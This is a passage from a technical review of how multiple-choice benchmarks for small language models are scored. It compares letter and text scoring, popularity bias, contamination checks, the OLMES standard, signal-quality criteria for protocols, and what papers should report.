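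A model might also choose an option because it names something well known. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with factual questions. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They built six versions of each question, five of which had the same correct answer but different wrong ones. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using zero-shot letter scoring.

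In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the correct one. On questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several facts, the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option averaged −0.86, compared with −0.23 when the wrong options were chosen at random. The design accounts for much of this difference, because every wrong answer in the trap is by definition more popular than the correct one. Accuracy is a better measure, and it was hardly lower in the trap than with random wrong options.

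| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular | All less popular | One very popular, two moderately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 26.1% |

Only the version in the last column lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 6 points. One famous name may stand out among less famous ones, or the moderately popular options may be more plausible. In another version, the correct answer was "None of the above". The models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34%. The two obscure names averaged about 27% each, so the famous name had only a modest advantage. These results suggest a limited preference for popular options in questions about names. They are weak evidence about HellaSwag or PIQA, whose options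 describe events and actions.

### Hidden knowledge or familiar wording?

The same study contains better evidence that letter scores can hide knowledge. Five models first answered the MuSiQue questions in their own words. The researchers then looked at how each model did on the popular-trap version of the questions it had answered correctly. With letter scoring, the models chose the right option only 52% of the time, ranging from 33.5% for Gemma-2-9B to 65% for Phi-4. The loss is probably smaller in ordinary five-shot tests, because in this study the wrong options were chosen to be tempting and the prompts had no examples.

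This supports the view that text scoring reveals knowledge that weak symbol binding conceals. The opposing view is that text scoring mostly rewards fluent or frequent wording. Which view is more accurate depends on the benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, choosing the most probable answer without seeing the question scores below chance, so a model has to use the question to do well under text scoring. It may still rely on superficial cues, such as words that often occur together, which were enough to answer many ARC-Easy questions.

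On HellaSwag and PIQA, models can get more than half of their above-chance score without seeing the question. Some of that may still reflect commonsense, since rejecting ripped jeans as bedding for a guinea pig requires some knowledge of the world. But a model can also reject a garbled sentence because it reads badly, and neither benchmark separates that skill from the ability to predict what would happen next.

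### Contamination and wrong answers

Both readings assume that the benchmark is not contaminated, meaning that the models did not see the test questions during training. To check for contamination, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and asked GPT-5 whether the results contained the question. It found 45% of the MMLU sample online and 0% of the HellaSwag sample, to the nearest percent. Ten large models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the rest. The gap was 3 points on ARC, and on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA the models did slightly worse on the questions found online.

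The MMLU gap does not prove memorisation, because questions that appear on study websites may also be easier. The search agreed with human checkers on 71% of questions, and most of its errors were missed copies. HellaSwag's questions can also be downloaded as a dataset, which a web search may not find, so the zero result is weak evidence against contamination.

Removing the contaminated questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing questions with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options, moved models by up to two places. The models were large and gave written answers, and most were separated by more than a point, so we can infer little from this test about closely matched small models.

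Some questions also have a faulty answer key. When Chizhov and colleagues checked HellaSwag, Gemini marked the official answer as wrong in 1.1% of questions and found more than one correct ending in 8.0%. The *BenchMarker* judge found more than one correct ending in 18%, so the estimate depends heavily on the judge. If a perfect model chose at random between two equally good endings in those questions, it would lose 4 to 9 points. Such errors limit the highest possible score, but they matter less for small models, which make many more mistakes.

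### The OLMo result on CommonsenseQA

OLMo-7B-0424 beats the much larger Llama3-70B on CommonsenseQA with letter scoring, perhaps because it was trained on similar questions. The lead is 1.8 standard errors by the unpaired formula, so it could be chance. But on most other tests OLMo is far behind even Llama3-8B. The table shows letter scores from Gu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | OLMo-7B-0424 | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B |
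|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 85.8% | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| Social IQA | 76.1% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 68.6% | 77.2% | 93.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.9% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| MMLU | 54.4% | 66.6% | 79.8% |
| HellaSwag | 50.0% | 63.8% | 89.1% |

OLMo-7B-0424 beats Llama3-8B by 12 points on CommonsenseQA and 6 on Social IQA, but trails it by 9 to 14 on the other four benchmarks. General practice with lettered options should have helped on all the exam-style tests. An advantage on only two benchmarks, both written by crowdworkers about everyday life, suggests that the training text contained questions from them or very similar ones. These could have come from the two benchmarks' public training sets, in which case the model need not have seen any test question.

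The advantage disappears with text scoring, where the model is within a point of Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA and almost 8 points behind it on Social IQA. If it had memorised the answers, its text scores would probably have risen too. It may instead have learned how the right option tends to differ from the wrong ones in these two tests, which helps only when the prompt lists the options.

A high letter score on CommonsenseQA is not in itself evidence that a model trained on the questions. Lee and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base gets 85.9% in its better format without solved examples, but it also gets 92.5% on ARC-Challenge, so the two scores are consistent. For OLMo-7B-0424, the Allen Institute publishes the training text, and searching it for CommonsenseQA and Social IQA questions would show whether the model trained on them.

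## Which protocol should be used to compare small models?

On CommonsenseQA, OLMo-7B-0424 beats Llama3-8B by 12 points with letter scoring and roughly ties with it with text scoring. Anyone who reports a single number has to choose between these results or combine them. Researchers have proposed four ways to handle such differences: adopt one documented standard, pick the protocol with the clearest signal, report a range over several protocols, or match the format to the benchmark.

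### One documented standard

Gu and colleagues compare four ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral-7B, including their own, that range from 54.9% to 78.6%. To address this variation, they released OLMES in 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025. It fixes the prompt, the five examples, the length correction for each benchmark and the averaging. A developer who follows it can compare a new model with about 40 others without rerunning them. The Allen Institute for AI's *OLMES LLM Evaluation Standard (v0.1)* also includes a command for testing Pythia-1B and the ten scores it should produce, so a team can check its own set-up first.

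Under the standard's most unusual rule, "better of two", the evaluator scores each model on each benchmark once with text and once with letters, then keeps the higher score. In the results for 15 base models, 37 of the 150 scores came from letters. The table shows how this rule affects the ten-benchmark average.

| Model | Text only | Letters only | Better of two | Benchmarks where letters won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
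| StableLM2-1.6B | 63.4% | 58.1% | 65.1% | 5 |
| Falcon-7B | 66.9% | 33.8% | 66.9% | 0 |
| Llama2-7B | 68.8% | 55.7% | 69.0% | 1 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 68.0% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 6 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 6 |
| Llama3-70B | 77.8% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 8 |

The argument for the rule is that neither format works for every model. Scoring only the answer letters would make Falcon-7B look close to useless, and scoring only the answer text would cut Llama3-70B's lead over Llama3-8B from 10 points to 7.

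The main objection to the rule is that it mixes letter scores and text scores in one column. OLMo-7B-0424's 75.5% is higher than its average in either format because the rule picks a format separately for each benchmark. Its 6.5-point lead over Llama2-7B is mostly a comparison of letter scores with text scores. On text scores alone, Llama2-7B is 0.8 points ahead.

The better-of-two rule also rewards models for learning the letter format. The original OLMo-7B scored higher with text than with letters on all ten benchmarks and averaged 65.3%. Its successor gains 10.2 points under the rule but only 2.7 on text. Some of the other 7.5 points may come from a better ability to compare options, which is useful in itself, but a reader can't tell how much.

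Taking the higher of two scores also favours lucky results. If a model were equally good in both formats and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the higher score would overstate its accuracy by up to about 0.8 points on average. The bias is smaller in practice because both formats use the same questions. Pythia-1B can't use letters on most benchmarks, but its letter score is the one taken on BoolQ because it is 56.8%, compared with 56.6% in the other format, a difference of two questions.

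Evaluators can fix most of this with little extra work. The rule already requires both scores, so a paper can print both and let readers compare models on the same format. Gu and colleagues mark the letter scores in their main table, and the software labels each score with its format.

A standard also helps only if people use it. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues compared tokenizers by ranking answer options by the perplexity of the whole text, including the question. That is a reasonable way to compare two models trained by the same team, but the scores can't be compared with OLMES results.

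Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), the successor to OLMES, is a workbench for evaluating models during training. It makes variants of a benchmark easy to define. The announcement gives the example "arc_challenge:mc:3shot", a task name that includes the multiple-choice format and the number of examples. This is a looser standard than giving every model the same five examples, but the name makes it easier to keep track of which protocol was used.

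The software reports a standard error and a minimum detectable effect with each score. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference that an evaluator can reliably tell from noise. Under the usual convention (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap between two models. If the models disagree on 20% of the ARC-Challenge questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 3.7 points. The software also matches two checkpoints' results question by question, which allows paired comparisons that aren't possible from most published tables. Neither feature accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the protocol.

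### The clearest signal

Qian and colleagues criticize Gu and colleagues for choosing their settings by convention and by accuracy, because a protocol that produces high scores may still produce noisy ones. A developer comparing small models during training needs scores that rise with training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. Qian and colleagues use one criterion for each of these properties.

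- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the number of training tokens and the score, averaged over models. It equals 1 if every model's score rises at every checkpoint.
- Non-randomness is (best final score − chance level) / noise. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last five checkpoints, averaged over models.
- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings of the models at neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the early part of training.

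These criteria come from *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which presents a multilingual collection of web text. To find benchmarks that could tell good training data from bad, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.46 billion parameters in nine languages and kept 84 of the 197 benchmarks they tried. Each benchmark needed a monotonicity of at least 0.5, a non-randomness of at least 3, and an average score at least 20 times the standard deviation between training runs with different seeds. They relaxed the last requirement for tasks with written answers.

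They scored the text of each answer rather than its letter because letter scores are random early in training. They divided each answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, which is safe when all the models share a tokenizer, and used pointwise mutual information (PMI) for harder tests such as translated versions of MMLU.

Penedo and colleagues could not find a reliable threshold for ranking consistency, so they recorded it but did not use it to select benchmarks. The Arabic version of Belebele, a reading test, passed with a consistency of 0.13, compared with 0.97 for Arabic HellaSwag. At 0.13, the order of the models at one checkpoint barely predicted their order at the next. A low value may just mean that the models are about equally good at a task, but then the task is little help in choosing between them.

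### What the 2026 comparison of protocols found

Qian and colleagues applied the criteria to whole protocols. They scored their 26 models of 2 billion parameters each on 80 tasks in four languages. To judge one choice, such as text against letters, they compared pairs of protocols that differed only in that choice. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it did better, averaged over the three criteria. They repeated the analysis on three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and far more training.

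| Option | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability as the metric | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy as the metric | 6% | 37% |
| Text scoring | 76% | 61% |
| Letter scoring | 20% | 38% |
| A single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

For the 2B models, five-shot prompting beat zero-shot in 70% of comparisons overall and in 84% of those on monotonicity. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters led narrowly, with a win rate of 55%. PMI did well on non-randomness (66%) but badly on monotonicity (18%), so it separated the best model from chance but didn't produce steady learning curves. The rule that gives the highest accuracy on a benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for tracking a model through training.

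Combining the best option for each choice gave a protocol that ranked sixth among the 264 that all four languages shared, close behind the best. A developer can apparently make most choices one at a time without losing much.

Five examples and several prompt wordings were still the better choice for the larger models. Accuracy became much more useful, with its win rate on monotonicity rising from 9% to 53%. Letter scoring improved mostly on ranking consistency, from 33% to 71%. These changes are consistent with the view that small models have not yet learned the letter format, but three models give only three pairs to compare, and Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive.

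### Why answer probability shows progress that accuracy hides

Answer probability ignores the wrong options. For a correct answer with log-likelihood S and n characters, the version that did best is

answer probability = exp(S / n)

averaged over the questions. Dividing by n makes it a typical probability per character, so it is far larger than the probability of the whole answer.

In the invented bath question, "coffee cup" had the highest score under the per-character rule, −0.70. Suppose the wrong answers keep their scores while the correct answer, "whirlpool bath", improves over four checkpoints.

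| Checkpoint | Log-likelihood of the correct answer | Per character | Answer probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18 | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | −15 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 3 | −12 | −0.8 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | −9 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer rises at every step, but accuracy changes only when that answer overtakes "coffee cup". A benchmark's accuracy still climbs gradually because its many questions are at different distances from that switch. At any checkpoint, though, only the questions near the switch change the accuracy, and some of them flip back and forth between right and wrong.

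The weakness of answer probability is that it also rises when a model only gets better at predicting text. If training raised the log-likelihood of all four answers by 0.2 per character, the model would make the same choices as before, but its answer probability would rise by 22%. Next-token training tends to have this effect, which partly explains the measure's high monotonicity. Training text written in the benchmark's style could also raise answer probability without teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones.

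Qian and colleagues also tested the correct answer's share of the probability given to the options,

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

where s₁ is the correct answer's score after any length correction, and the others are the scores of the wrong options. This share doesn't change if all the scores rise by the same amount. It did better than accuracy but well short of answer probability, though only the Norwegian tasks allowed the comparison.

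The competition that TII co-organised on early-training tests gives mixed evidence. Each entry's score was based 50% on the smoothness and direction of its learning curves, 10% on ranking consistency, and 40% on the average lead of a model trained on science-heavy text over one trained only on web pages.

One winning team, Noor, used the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and found that this gave much smoother curves than accuracy did. Another, Morai, subtracted the average log-probability of the wrong answers. The third, Shaikespear, divided the log-likelihood of the correct answer by its length. This is the logarithm of the answer probability above, though the unit of length may differ. On the benchmark MMLU Pro, Shaikespear's measure did worse than accuracy, with an overall score of 0.63 against 0.75.

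Shaikespear's result doesn't fit the organisers' conclusion that confidence-based metrics consistently beat accuracy. The two teams that preferred a probability measure both compared the right answer with the wrong ones, which removes a general gain in fluency. This comparison seems the safer design when the models differ in training data.

Morai and Noor also kept only the questions on which the competition's models improved during training. This raised Morai's overall score from 0.72 to 0.80. The selection is partly circular, since questions chosen because models improved on them will show improvement, although the organisers held back some checkpoints to limit overfitting.

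### No ground truth

Qian and colleagues concede that nobody knows which protocol is best during training, so the three criteria are proxies. A protocol could do well on all three while measuring something narrow. For example, if one collection of training text happened to contain many exam pages, letter scoring might rank it first at every checkpoint, and that ranking would be consistent even if the text were no better in other ways.

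HellaSwag had higher signal quality and ranking consistency than the science benchmarks in the competition, but science-trained and web-trained models scored similarly on it, so it received zero on the criterion that compared them. Its consistent rankings would not have helped a developer choose between the two training collections.

The best way to choose a protocol is to test whether it detects differences between models that developers already know about, as TII did with the science-trained model. Heineman and colleagues' decision accuracy is a similar test that measures whether small models rank training data the way larger ones do. TII also reports that rankings on text-scored MMLU and ARC-Easy at 200 billion training tokens mostly stayed the same up to 1 trillion, though not in every configuration.

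### A range over several protocols

If no protocol is clearly right, a paper could report how the score varies across the reasonable ones. Parupudi cites an early version of this argument in *State of What Art?* (2024), where Mizrahi and colleagues tested many paraphrased instructions for each task. They argued that one prompt gives a single point from a distribution, and that papers should report the whole distribution. Based on 26 configurations, Parupudi proposes publishing each score as a band, along with the share of questions the model gets right under every configuration.

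Without scores from several configurations, a reader can't know whether a lead depends on an arbitrary choice. But the range of each model's scores is a poor way to compare models. Mixtral-8x7B scored between 47.6% and 66.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B between 39.5% and 60.8%. These ranges overlap by about 13 points, yet Mixtral-8x7B scored higher in all 26 configurations. A bad configuration usually lowers both models' scores, which widens the ranges without affecting the ranking.

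The gap between two models is more useful to report. A paper could give the lowest and highest values of that gap across protocols, or the number of protocols in which each model leads. Qwen3-4B's lead over Gemma4-E4B, which reverses in 12 of the 26 configurations, would then look very different from Mixtral's lead over Llama.

A model's range of scores also depends on which protocols the evaluators choose. The share of questions it gets right under every configuration can fall but never rise as they add more, so that share can't be interpreted without a list of the configurations. Parupudi notes that a reader who rejects probability scoring for chat models would drop two of the 26 configurations. For base models, a reader might drop the other 24, which all depend on written answers.

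Using several prompt wordings is a modest version of the same idea, and the win rates support it. The evaluator should average over the wordings, not take the best one. In Qian and colleagues' data, the best wording's accuracy was already 3.0 points above the average at the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, when the models had learned very little. Taking the maximum therefore raised non-randomness partly just by picking the highest score.

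Qian and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU hours to evaluate their 26 small models, or roughly 38 hours for each of the 286 checkpoints. This includes tasks with written answers. Developers can run a few variants of a prompt but probably not the full grid at every checkpoint.

Using fewer questions saves compute, but the usual way of choosing them may make rankings less stable. Parupudi found that the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones were also unusually sensitive to the configuration. On average, 96% of the models switched between right and wrong on one of these questions as the configuration changed, compared with 85% over the full set. Four to seven of the 12 models could rank first on the selected questions, depending on how ties in the selection were broken, compared with four on the full set. The average was 5.7 models for the selected questions and 5.1 for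 a random 100, so most of the instability came from having fewer questions.

### A format for each benchmark

The results of Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the format for each benchmark, with text for HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, and letters for ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Every model would get the same format on a given benchmark, which would avoid the better-of-two rule's problem of mixed scales.

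The data of Gu and colleagues support half of this. Text was at least as good as letters for all 15 models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and for 14 on PIQA. But text was also better for 8 to 11 of the 15 models on the exam-style benchmarks, because many couldn't answer by letter. Among newer models, Llama-3.2-1B still does better with text on five-shot ARC-Easy, while Qwen3-8B-Base does better with letters on HellaSwag. The best format therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so fixing it by task puts some models at a disadvantage.

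Choosing a format for each question doesn't solve this yet, since Lee and colleagues' classifier may have gained from seeing the answer key.

*Global PIQA* instead uses byte-corrected text scores for base models and written answers for the rest. This suits what each kind of model can do, but it puts the two kinds on different scales, so a gap between a base model and its instruction-trained version would combine the effects of training and format. *Global PIQA* also reduces the need for a length correction by removing, where possible, questions whose two solutions differ by more than 25 bytes. New benchmarks can avoid some protocol choices this way, but the answers in HellaSwag and OpenBookQA are already fixed.

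### The choice depends on the purpose

For choosing training data, the evidence favours scoring the text of each answer, with five fixed examples and an average over several prompt wordings. The proxy models have the same size and tokenizer, and most are too weak to answer by letter, so letter scores would mainly show which data taught the exam format first. Developers should use a second measure alongside accuracy, preferably one that compares the right answer with the wrong ones. They should also include a benchmark known to respond to the kind of difference they are testing.

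Answer probability is easier to defend for tracking one model's training, because the model is compared only with its earlier self and steadily improving prediction is part of what the developer wants to see. If accuracy stays flat, though, a rise in answer probability should not be read as a gain in knowledge. Text and letter scores should be plotted as separate curves, because a curve showing the better of the two would bend upwards once the model learned to answer by letter, as OLMo-7B-0424 did on MMLU.

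Picking a finished model for use is a different problem, because the user can adapt the prompt to the model. If the model will choose from lists, letter scores are the relevant ones. If it will write answers, a test of written answers is better than either kind of log-likelihood score. If a team plans to train a base model further, the better-of-two score is a sensible estimate of what the model can already do in a format that suits it. The team can also fairly use each model's best prompt if it picks the prompt on questions not used for the final scores.

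### What a paper must state

In Gu and colleagues' survey of ARC-Challenge results, the entries for the Mistral 7B paper carry a question mark for both the format and the length correction, meaning that the paper left them unclear or mixed several approaches. A five-shot score is comparable with another only if readers can check that the following match:

1. The exact model version, whether it is a base model, and any start token or reduced numerical precision.
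2. The part of the benchmark used, the number of questions, and the random seed if they are a sample.
3. The full prompt, including instructions, separators and spaces.
4. The five examples and their order, or the method and seeds for drawing them.
5. Whether the harness scored text, letters or the hybrid on each benchmark. A better-of-two score needs both results.
6. The length correction, including its unit, or the neutral prompt used for PMI.
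7. The metric, and how the paper averages over prompts, subjects and benchmarks, including any rescaling.
8. The evaluation software, its version, and what it does with prompts that are too long.
9. The standard error of each score, and a file of per-question results so that others can make paired comparisons.
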